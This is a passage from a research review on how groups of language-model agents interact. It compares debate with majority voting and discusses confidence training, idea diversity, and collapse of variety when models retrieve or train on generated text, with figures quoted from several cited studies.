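In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison with groups of five agents. They used seven sets of questions, two on everyday reasoning and one each on arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and people's preferences between chatbot replies. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
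| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| The same, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate with fewer links, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote came first for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones.

For Qwen, voting's whole lead over debate comes from the arithmetic test, where a single agent scored 81%, the vote 99% and two-round debate 76%. Without arithmetic, debate scores 73.4% and voting 73.2%, though for Llama voting still leads by about 2.5 points. If agents converge, a vote among them is little more accurate than one agent's answer, which would explain a fall from 99% to about 81%. But the arithmetic score was 67% after five rounds of debate, so debate probably made the individual answers worse too. This is hard to reconcile with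 Choi and colleagues' statement that agents' average accuracy was essentially flat across rounds.

With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, two-round debate and voting scored almost the same on the two question sets tested. Giving the smaller Qwen agents different professional personas helped debate in medicine, where it scored 84.2% against 82.4% for voting. In school mathematics, debate with personas scored 80.3%, against 93.7% for voting.

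### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counts. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's count. Choi and colleagues prove that if an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, its expected belief after the next round is the same as before. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition.

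Suppose an agent has 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads the answers of three peers, each of whom is right with probability 0.6.

| Peers who are right | Chance | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 6 to 7 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7 to 6 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8 to 5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 9 to 4 | 0.69 |

The agent's possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.60, so on average the agent has learned nothing. But a majority vote among the three peers is right whenever at least two of them are, which happens 64.8% of the time.

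Debating before the vote would not help. Suppose three agents each have counts of 6 to 4 in favor of the right answer. If each agent adds all three first answers, including its own, to its counts and then answers again, a vote on the new answers is right 64.6% of the time. The new answers are as accurate on average as the first ones, but they are no longer independent.

The belief is a martingale, like that of the ideal forecaster described earlier, but here that isn't a sign of good reasoning. This calculation takes the right answer as given, and an ideal reasoner who receives useful evidence should then move towards that answer on average. An agent whose belief stays at 0.6 on average is treating its peers' answers as new evidence when they reflect only what it already believed.

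Choi and colleagues also extend Condorcet's result on voting to questions with several options. A large group can choose the right answer even if each agent is right less than half the time, as long as each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other answer. Voting still fails when agents favour a wrong answer.

The theorem applies to real debates only to the extent that agents update their beliefs the way it assumes. Its updating rule adds one count for each answer, whether the answer comes with a flawless proof or with no reasons at all. The theorem therefore does not show what happens when agents can recognise a better argument.

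### A theorem in favour of debate

However, a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, as described by Yoa and colleagues, gives conditions under which the result of a debate is more likely to be right than the initial majority. It assumes that each response comes from an underlying "concept", roughly a way of understanding the problem, and that once the concept is fixed, neither the question nor the earlier discussion affects what an agent writes. At least one agent must also start with a response that fits the true concept better than any false one. The remaining conditions are milder and technical.

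In this model, some responses are stronger evidence than others. Suppose two views of a problem seem equally plausible, and three agents respond. One offers a proof that is 20 times as likely to appear if the first view is true. The other two each offer a weak argument that is three times as likely to appear if the second view is true. The odds for the first view are 20 / (3 × 3), or about 2.2 to 1, even though that view would lose a vote by two to one. If the proof were only five times as likely under the first view, the odds would favour the majority's view.

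Yoa and colleagues regard the two theorems as compatible, because debate is neutral when agents have the same information and influence, and helpful when a right answer stands out. That seems correct, but the theorem of Hu and colleagues assumes much of what a debate would need to achieve. Its conditions guarantee that at least one agent starts with a strong right answer and that the others weigh it properly. How often real agents meet these conditions is a question for experiments.

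### Confidence that tracks correctness

A group can give better answers more weight by having its agents state how sure they are. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents weight each answer by its stated confidence and confident answers are more often right. In the example above, if a right peer adds 1.5 counts and a wrong one adds 1, the agent's expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.62. If the wrong peers are more confident instead, it falls to 0.58.

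Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs by rewarding right answers and confidence scores that matched an agent's accuracy, including when the agent revised an answer after reading others' scores. They also tried starting debates from more varied answers. Each group had five agents and debated for five rounds. The table gives results for MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that they did not use in training.

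| Method | MMLU, Qwen | MMLU, Llama | GPQA, Qwen | GPQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, no debate | 76.4% | 71.1% | 33.5% | 29.0% |
| Ordinary debate | 72.7% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 31.6% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.3% | 68.7% | 33.4% | 32.1% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 76.9% | 72.0% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| Both changes | 76.9% | 71.3% | 36.1% | 35.2% |

Training models to express accurate confidence took debate from worse than a vote on MMLU to slightly better. Some of the gain may come from the extra training itself, since the vote uses the original models. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained another version to pick the best answer without a reward for accurate confidence. When both versions started from varied answers, the one trained to express confidence scored higher in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, although some of the differences were tiny.

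### More varied first answers

A debate is unlikely to reach the right answer if no model proposes it. Zhu and colleagues therefore drew ten answers to each question and started the debate from the five most varied. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen, and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

As the table shows, this did not raise accuracy by a comparable amount. On MMLU, debate from varied answers still scored below an ordinary vote for both models. Choosing for variety brings in right answers that would have been missing, but it also reduces the lead of right answers that were already ahead. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are all different and wrong. The most varied set of five must include all three wrong answers, which leaves room for only two right ones. Agents that can't judge the reasoning then have a less reliable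 majority to follow.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that varied first answers improve a debate's chance of success, but their proof assumes that more distinct answers never lower that chance. In the ordinary debates they ran, initial variety correlated only very weakly with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). Variety may help mainly when agents can also identify the better answers. But on MMLU, combining variety with trained confidence did no better than trained confidence alone.

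### Private critique

An agent may also check the reasoning it reads and form its own judgement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this *private critique* to the counting model. After reading the other agents' answers, an agent adds them to its counts, plus some counts from its own critique. Debate improves the agent's expected belief if the critique favours the right answer more strongly than the agent did before.

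Return to the agent with counts of 6 to 4. It hears three peers as before and adds two counts from its own critique. If the critique only repeated its existing belief, 1.2 of those two counts would go to the right answer. If 1.6 go there instead, its expected belief becomes

(6 + 1.8 + 1.6) / 15 ≈ 0.627.

The agent gains 0.027 in this round. The same advantage of 0.4 counts adds 0.020 in the next round and 0.016 in the one after, because the agent already holds more counts each time. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar material, so their errors become more correlated and the final vote does less to cancel them out. Liu and colleagues argue that this is why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

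Researchers trained models to be better critics by showing them two of their own solutions to a mathematics problem, usually with different answers, and rewarding a correct final answer. The ordinary training used the same problems without the paired solutions. The results below are averages over four sets of competition-style problems, for five agents and one round of debate.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: debate | Critique training: vote | Critique training: debate |
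|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

This is better evidence for discussion than the confidence results, because each debate can be compared with a vote by the same trained model. Debate added almost nothing to the vote's score after ordinary training, and 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points after critique training, which also improved the vote. But debate still lowered the 4B model's score on MATH500, the largest of the four sets, from 87.0% to 85.9%. The largest gains came on the smaller sets, including two years of the AIME competition with only 30 problems each.

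### More influence for agents that are right

Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate could improve answers if agents never switched from right answers to wrong ones. They checked each agent's answers against the answer key and froze any agent that answered correctly. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose to 82.9%, well above the vote's 76.9%. This is an upper bound, since nobody has the answer key in practice.

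They then used the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous majority. In the other, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions clearly improved on ordinary debate, but neither beat the vote on average, with scores between 74% and 76%. This is to be expected, because steering agents towards the majority adds no information that the vote lacks.

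In *Physics of Agents*, neighbours with the right answer to a mathematics problem also had somewhat more influence, without any special rule to favour them. Yoa and colleagues tried to use debate only where it was likely to help. In their system, a lead agent answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if the probabilities it gave the words of its answer indicate doubt. These probabilities were related to accuracy, which was 85.5% when the least certain word in the answer had a probability of at least 0.99 and 50.9% when that probability was below 0.5.

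On the MATH-500 problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 74.8% after a debate among three agents, 86.4% with a vote of seven and 87.2% with the lead-agent system. The lead-agent system solved only four more problems than the vote, but it used about a fifth as much text. Avoiding unnecessary discussion therefore saved a lot of computation, but the evidence that it improved accuracy over voting is weak.

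### Forecasts

When agents read one another's forecasts, agreement is easy to mistake for accuracy, because moving to the group's average forecast lowers their average error whether or not the event happens. Suppose three agents give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then all move to 0.7. The *Brier score*, a common measure of a forecast's error, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The agents' average error falls from 0.117 to 0.09 if the event happens, and from 0.517 to 0.49 if it doesn't.

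The agents' individual scores improve by the same amount either way, although the exchange revealed nothing about the event. Averaging the original forecasts would also have given 0.7. So to show that discussion helps, researchers need to compare the group's final forecast with the average of the forecasts its members made independently.

The forecasting debates of He and colleagues, described earlier, give only indirect evidence, because testing for entrenchment doesn't show whether debate produced better forecasts than averaging would have.

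### Generating ideas

For open-ended tasks, a group that agrees quickly may have discarded most of its useful ideas. Chen and colleagues studied this with groups of agents that wrote research proposals on 20 topics. In each session, the agents discussed one topic and an editor agent turned the discussion into a single proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per topic and measured how much the proposals differed using the Vendi score, which is the effective number of distinct items. The score's rankings matched the judgements of five experts in 87% of comparisons.

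The make-up of the groups had a large effect on how much variety they produced. Groups of junior researchers with no leader scored 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. Groups with a senior leader produced about as little variety as groups whose agents had no roles. In groups without a hierarchy, however, senior personas produced more variety than junior ones, so seniority alone did not cause the loss. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

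The expert groups' proposals were rated 8.50 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.88 for the junior groups' proposals. Chen and colleagues consider this a small gain for such a large loss of variety. DeepSeek-V3 gave the ratings and also wrote the proposals in the main experiments, so the ratings are a weak basis for judging the trade-off.

Larger groups added little variety, with the Vendi score rising only from about 3.1 for three agents to 3.3 for seven. Chen and colleagues describe this as a steep fall in variety per agent. Each session produces one proposal whatever the group's size, however, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents. Stronger models didn't fix the lack of variety either. Among single models, those with heavier post-training for desired behaviour produced a narrower range of ideas without a matching gain in quality.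 GPT-5.1's proposals stayed similar whatever roles and forms of discussion the researchers tried.

Limiting what agents read did more to keep their ideas varied. When agents wrote their first ideas before seeing anyone else's, the discussion began with clearly more variety than a standard one, though this advantage was mainly early. Splitting a group into subgroups restored variety midway through the discussion and kept more critical exchanges going later. Mixing DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in one group did not change which team structures produced the most variety, so using different models does not remove the effect of a hierarchy.

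### Can a group keep producing new ideas?

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied much longer conversations. They let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or outside information, and ran three such conversations with each of five models. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages soon stopped drifting further from its starting point. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length covered a considerably wider range of meaning.

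Kong and colleagues then tested 13 kinds of change, including different prompts, larger groups, random interruptions and mixing models from different developers. None reliably restored variety while keeping the conversations coherent. Training a model to produce diverse output made separate conversations less alike, but only because each broke down into its own repetitive nonsense.

These results are weaker evidence about groups of different models than they may appear. Most conditions had only three runs per model, and the researchers corrected strictly for multiple comparisons, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The agents also had no task, so models with different knowledge had little reason to use it.

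It is also doubtful that the exchange between agents caused the narrowing, since a single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in much the same way. The variety of the groups' output fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds, on a Vendi score adjusted for sample size. The gap between models and people on a similar measure was 0.31. Most of the difference from human discussion therefore seems to be present in the models' output from the start, and adding more copies to the discussion does little to widen the range of what they produce.

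## What happens when systems search and rewrite a common pool of generated text?

AI systems can influence one another without exchanging a single message, because one system may find and cite a page that another wrote. The process can form a loop:

1. A system answers a question using pages that a search step found.
2. Someone publishes the answer as an article.
3. A search engine ranks the article alongside older pages on the subject.
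4. Another system retrieves the article, perhaps together with the pages behind it, and cites them all in a new answer.

At step 2 the claim appears on one more page without anyone having checked it again, and at step 4 that page can look like extra evidence. Suppose the claim on the original page has a 70% chance of being true, or odds of 7 to 3, and four systems each publish an article repeating it. A reader that mistook the five pages for independent sources would raise those odds to the fifth power and get about 69 to 1, or nearly 99%, even though the chance is still 70%. Step 3 can make the mistake harder to notice if the new articles push a page that disagrees out of the results.

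### How much of the web is generated?

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Measured shares are much lower and depend on what researchers count.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English-language articles from the web archive Common Crawl. The share written mostly by AI reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used the same archive but sampled all kinds of pages, old and new. In July 2026, 10% of them showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release.

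Both estimates rely on detectors, programs that look for the language patterns of generated text. Graphite tested three of them on articles that predate ChatGPT and were almost certainly written by people, and each wrongly flagged less than 2%. The detectors also missed less than 2% of 6,000 articles that GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the test. Errors of that size would barely change an estimate of 50%. They matter more for Pew's 10%, since its detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT existed.

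The tests used unedited output from three known models, so they don't show how well detectors handle drafts that a person has revised. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles are now a mixture of human and AI writing. Someone might also ask a chatbot for the best films ever made and write up its list in their own words. A detector should classify that article as human-written, even though the list came from a model.

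Systems that search the web already cite a good deal of generated text. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran one of the detectors on pages that ChatGPT cited and classified 38.9% as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These figures are hard to reconcile with a statement by Graphite, where both researchers work, that generated articles largely do not appear in ChatGPT. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. Most questions in *RAG Collapse* asked for comparisons of products, businesses or places, which marketers have good reason to write about. For the more general questions, the June figure was 27.5%.

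### Which pages does the search step pick?

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) built an early version of the loop. They started with a collection of human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four public test sets. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, first answered the questions without searching the collection, and the researchers added the answers to it. In later rounds the models answered using documents retrieved from the collection, and the researchers added those answers too.

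Generated documents rose quickly in the rankings. After the first addition, they took 20–58% of the top five places under BM25, a standard method that scores documents by the words they share with the question, and 65–86% under three methods that compare embeddings. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. The experiment's design caused some of this, because the models wrote text for the same questions the researchers later searched for, and nobody added new human text.

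Adding generated text usually made a right answer easier to find at first. But from the first round to the tenth, the share of questions with a right answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth on the two test sets reported in most detail. The models' accuracy hardly changed. By the tenth round, the top results almost always contained the right answer for questions the models got right, and almost never for questions they got wrong. Fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong per round. The models' errors had become stable because documents that could have corrected them no longer ranked highly.

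Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) compared ordinary generated pages with hostile ones in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages through Google, then added one generated page per round for 20 rounds, until two thirds of the pool was generated. To make each ordinary page, GPT-5-nano combined several of the original pages into one article and worked in their distinctive keywords, imitating *search engine optimisation*, the practice of writing pages to rank highly. To make each hostile page, it wrote an engaging draft and then replaced correct details with plausible false ones.

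The researchers ranked the pages in two ways, with BM25 and with GPT-5-nano itself.

| Generated pages | Ranking | Share of top ten, pool half generated | Share of top ten, pool two thirds generated | Share of citations at the end | Answer accuracy, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | BM25 | 68% | 81% | 87% | 68.2%, 67.7% |
| Ordinary | Language model | 76% | 80% | 82% | 68.4%, 70.2% |
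| Hostile | BM25 | 24% | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2%, 65.6% |
| Hostile | Language model | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% | 68.4%, 67.9% |

Neither BM25 nor the language model kept out the ordinary pages. The language model filtered out nearly all the hostile ones. BM25 let a fair number of hostile pages through, but the model that wrote the answers cited almost none of them.

Yu and colleagues describe the ordinary case as deceptively healthy, because accuracy held up while the sources became less diverse. The generated pages in this case helped accuracy, since 67% of them were factually correct, compared with 52% of the originals, but they added no evidence beyond the pages they combined. The experiment also didn't create a feedback loop, because the system's answers never went back into the pool.

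The evidence that hostile pages lowered accuracy is weak. When the language model ranked the pages, accuracy varied by 2.4 points (from 66.6% to 69.0%) even though hardly any hostile pages reached the top ten, so the 2.6-point loss with BM25 could be mostly noise. The hostile pages may also have been too easy to filter out. The generator wrote them without seeing the original pages, so it couldn't borrow keywords from the originals as it did for the ordinary pages. A determined attacker would borrow those keywords.

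Search can also narrow the range of topics it returns. In a mathematical model of a shared document library, *The Crowded Embedding Space* finds that niche topics drop out of the results suddenly once popular content passes a critical density.

### When a model retrieves its own pages

Druck and Smith closed the loop. They collected 1,019 questions and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cited in response. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times from the pages it was given. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the answer. The articles entered the next round in one of three ways:

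- In Replace All, ten new articles replaced all the previous pages.
- In Replace One, one new article replaced one of the original pages.
- In Search, one new article joined a growing pool, and a search step picked the ten most relevant passages.

A comparison question, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?", counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items. A general question, such as how to improve one's personal branding, counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged all ten sampled pairs of answers to be paraphrases. The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed before and after the simulation.

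| Simulation | Model | Comparison questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search, larger sample | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

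Of the 1,528 simulations, about 8% met the definition of collapse at the start and 1,216 (79.6%) met it at the end. Answers did not collapse in control runs with no self-written pages.

After a single self-written page replaced an original, 23% of the comparison questions had collapsed, close to the 29% that collapsed when every page was self-written.

GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different answers to the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" After five rounds, all ten answers named the same streamers. One streamer who had appeared in half the answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was gone. Nine repeats of the simulation ended with different lists, so who stayed depended partly on chance. Answers that were longer and named more items at the start were somewhat less likely to converge.

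The answers narrowed faster than they would have by chance alone. If each of the ten new articles in Replace All had named a streamer with a probability equal to his share of the current pages, the chance that two random pages differed about him would have fallen by a tenth per round on average, leaving 35% of the original variety after ten rounds. But the models amplified what they read. Items generally appeared in more answers than pages, and the number of answers naming an item levelled off once about five of the ten pages named it. The process resembles a group with a majority force above 1, where small leads grow.

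### Why does a model's own page have so much influence?

When models were given one page they had written along with the original pages, they cited their own page 38.9% of the time. They cited human-written originals 7.4% of the time and AI-generated originals 9.4%, so AI-generated text in general had little advantage over human-written text.

Models might have cited the self-written pages more often because those pages were better. GPT-5.2 rated every page on eight qualities, and the self-written ones scored higher on most, especially on answering the question directly. Druck and Smith therefore compared only pages with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Models still cited 38.2% of the self-written pages in this group and 13.3% of the others. In a regression that controlled for all eight ratings, self-written pages had an advantage of 26 percentage points, and AI-generated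 originals had none.

The results suggest that models prefer their own writing, as earlier research on models used as judges has found. The experiment could not determine whether models prefer the content or the style. A model may cite a page because it contains the answer the model would have given anyway.

The self-written page might instead attract citations because it answers exactly the question the model has been asked and summarises the other pages in front of the model. A similar page by a person or a different model might attract just as many. The quality ratings control for this only partly, because two pages with full marks for directness can still differ in how closely they fit the question. Druck and Smith propose testing whether one model favours pages that another wrote. If it does, "self-preference" would be the wrong name, but the loop would be more worrying because it would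 work across developers. They also describe a 2025 simulation by Wang and colleagues in which different models that shared a database became more alike over time.

### Does the open web work like the simulation?

The simulations show what could happen if a model keeps retrieving its own pages, but not how often that happens. Replace All and Replace One guarantee that the model retrieves them. The Search version is more realistic because the new articles must outrank the originals, but it includes no new articles from other sources. On the real web, people and other models keep publishing, and most popular questions have far more than a few dozen pages.

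The starting data are some reassurance. About 40% of the original pages for the comparison questions in the Replace One experiments were already AI-generated, yet only about 3% of those questions had collapsed before the model read its own articles. Nobody knows how many of those pages came from the same model's answers to the same question, which seem to be the ones that matter. Druck and Smith say that they have not proved such collapse is already happening. (A later section covers real cases of chatbots citing generated sources.)

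Collapse in these simulations is a form of homogenisation, and it says little about accuracy, because the researchers left out factual questions.

Search companies could filter out generated pages or near-duplicates, and may already do so. Detectors of generated text would miss articles in which a person rewrote a model's answer, and a few missed pages might be enough to spread a belief among AI systems. Removing near-duplicates helps only when varied pages exist, and it can hide a real consensus.

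### Shared documents without a loop

Agents that read the same documents can behave alike even if none of them wrote the documents. Song (2026) tested this with trading agents in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a spotlight talk at a financial AI workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

All the agents saw the same market data, followed the same cautious risk rules and could not communicate. Song varied only the overlap ratio, the fraction of retrieved documents that the agents shared. As it rose from 0 to 1 in tests on minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. Herding increased, the agents' combined positions became more volatile, and their actions followed the market more closely. Average profits did not systematically improve.

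The higher volatility is roughly what one would expect from the correlation. Under the earlier variance formula for correlated votes, raising the correlation between ten agents' positions from 0.04 to 0.41 makes typical swings in their total almost twice as large, even if each agent trades no more than before.

Song concludes that shared information alone can cause herding and make such systems fragile. The study's design supports the claim about herding well, though "herding" here means acting alike, since no agent saw another's choices. The claim about fragility needs a different test, because these were backtests, which replay past prices, so the agents' trades could not change prices and thereby affect what the others did next.

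### What repeated rewriting does to a text

Text can also change each time a system rewrites it. Researchers study this with *transmission chains*, which work like the game of telephone. Each model receives only the previous model's text and an instruction, and passes on its own version.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 human-written texts. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers tracked each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and looked for *attractors*, the values towards which chains drift from different starting points. For each property they fitted a straight line:

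value after 50 steps = I + s × starting value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process converges on I/(1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − |s|. For example, if I = 6 and s = 0.4 for reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling, the attractor is at 10 years and has a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at 20 years reaches 14 after one chain and 11.6 after a second, while one that starts at 5 rises to 8 and then 9.2.

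Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. Attractors were strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it, so models drifted more when the instruction gave them more freedom. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly towards zero. Comparing models after a single step could be misleading. When told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic.

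The straight line can hide differences between chains. A strength of 1 means that the starting value no longer predicts the end value, but the chains may still end in different places. Llama's texts, for instance, split into a more positive and a less positive cluster, and a single attractor position can't describe both.

An older theory predicts a similar drift. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish about chains of learners who use Bayes' theorem, each learning from data that the previous one produced. Over time, the learners' beliefs drift away from the evidence and towards what they expected before they saw any data, a result that *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) also describes. Suppose each learner sees ten tosses of a coin, estimates its bias and produces ten new tosses with that bias for the next learner.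 If everyone starts with a mild expectation of a fair coin, equivalent to having seen one head and one tail, the average estimate moves a sixth of the way towards 50% at each step. If the first coin lands heads 90% of the time, the tenth learner's estimate will average about 56%, even though every learner used the evidence correctly.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase sentences in chains of 50 steps. When the program always took the most likely next token, the chains soon repeated themselves. One model kept switching between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the program drew tokens at random, the chains produced many more distinct sentences, and some kept producing new ones. Alternating between two models or several prompts also added variety, though some sentences still recurred.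 *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that repeatedly translating text through several languages and back distorted information.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured which facts survive when a text passes from one model to the next. They sent a 195-word news article through a chain of 100 copies of Gemini 3 Flash, each of which had to share the important parts with the next, and repeated this 100 times. On average, about nine of 26 marked details remained, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Names and other central details tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. Asking for a final version for a human reader did not bring them back.

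In a separate test, texts that began with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence. A tentative claim can therefore end up sounding more certain without any new evidence. People who read the final texts rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts correctly.

The instruction explains some of the loss, since a model asked for the important parts is supposed to leave things out. But summaries on the web also omit details, and when they omit attributions, it is harder for the next system to recognise that several pages rely on the same source.

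## What happens when systems are trained on one another's text?

Models that train only on generated text lose rare content within a few generations, but the loss is much smaller if developers keep the original data in the training set. Training on other models' text can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, though it tends to make the models more alike.

### How rare claims disappear

*Model collapse* is a loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when successive generations of models are trained on data generated by earlier ones. Chance alone can cause it. Suppose a certain claim appears in 1% of a large collection of texts, and a developer trains a model on 100 texts chosen at random from that collection. The chance that none of the 100 contains the claim is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. In that case, a model that can only repeat its training text will never produce the claim, and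 neither will any similar model trained only on its output.

A claim that survives the first generation runs the same kind of risk in the next. If every model trains on 100 texts by the model before it, the odds develop like this:

| Generations | Chance that the claim has gone | Chance that two random texts make different claims, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 2 | 53% | 98% |
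| 10 | 84% | 90% |

Most of the rare claims vanish, while a broad measure of variety barely changes. A claim that starts with a 1% share keeps that share on average, because in the 16% of cases where it survives ten generations, it has become about six times as common. Eventually one claim replaces all the others. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that each outcome's chance of taking over equals its original share.

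Low temperatures speed this up. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two one-word answers, so a model's 60–40 preference becomes 69–31 in its output. If each new model learned exactly the shares in the previous model's output and wrote at the same temperature, the leading answer would reach 84% in the second generation and 96% in the third.

Real language models can sometimes work out a claim they have never read, so a missing claim isn't always lost for good. But this example also leaves out the errors that real models make when they can't fully represent their data or when training stops short of the best fit.

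In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues formalised the problem and repeatedly trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on its own output. According to Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025), rare patterns usually fade first, while average performance still looks stable. Later generations become narrower and less accurate, and in extreme cases produce nonsense.

### Keeping the original data

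Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that new data normally joins the old data instead of replacing it. To see how much difference this makes, suppose each model estimates one number, such as an average height, from a batch of measurements, then generates a batch of the same size, centered on its estimate, for the next model. Let v be the expected squared error of an estimate from one batch of real measurements.

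If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds another v, and the error after ten generations is 10v. If developers keep everything, the batch in generation k is only 1/k of the total. Its random error moves the estimate 1/k as far and adds v/k² to the squared error:

total error = v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is 1.55v. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) cites work claiming that the same limit holds for all models, though most of the results on keeping data come from small models.

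Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, a 2025 position paper by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, discusses the conflicting definitions. If collapse means that errors grow without limit, keeping the data prevents it in the example. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) defines it as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. The example's error of 1.55v would probably count as collapse under that definition, because it is about 15 times the 0.1v that ten batches of real measurements would give. Whichever definition is used, adding the nine generated batches made the estimate less accurate than the first real batch alone.

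Ott cites a result called "strong model collapse", which can occur when as little as 0.1% of the training data is generated. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. That can only be true of recovery for a model cut off from its original data, since a developer who still has the data can start again. Ott proves, for two simple statistical models, that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or developers retain the data.

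In practice, developers are unlikely to replace all their earlier data. Vu and colleagues reviewed the published training data of the Llama, GPT and Phi families and found that developers reused earlier data and added newly collected web text. Papers about models released after 2023 give too little detail to check whether this continues. Keeping old data offers the least protection where there was little of it. *Position* (2026) argues that generated text can more easily overwhelm the small amounts of real text in low-resource languages, in dialects and from marginalised viewpoints.

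### What models gain from one another's text

The web contains text from many models, so a new model is likely to train on other models' output as well as its predecessor's. Vu and colleagues simulated this with three copies of OPT-350m, another small model. They first trained one copy on questions about physics, chemistry and biology, one on school mathematics questions and one on school science questions. In each of 15 rounds, the models completed prompts from these sets, and the researchers pooled their completions. Each model then trained on 12,500 texts drawn from its original data, the pool or both.

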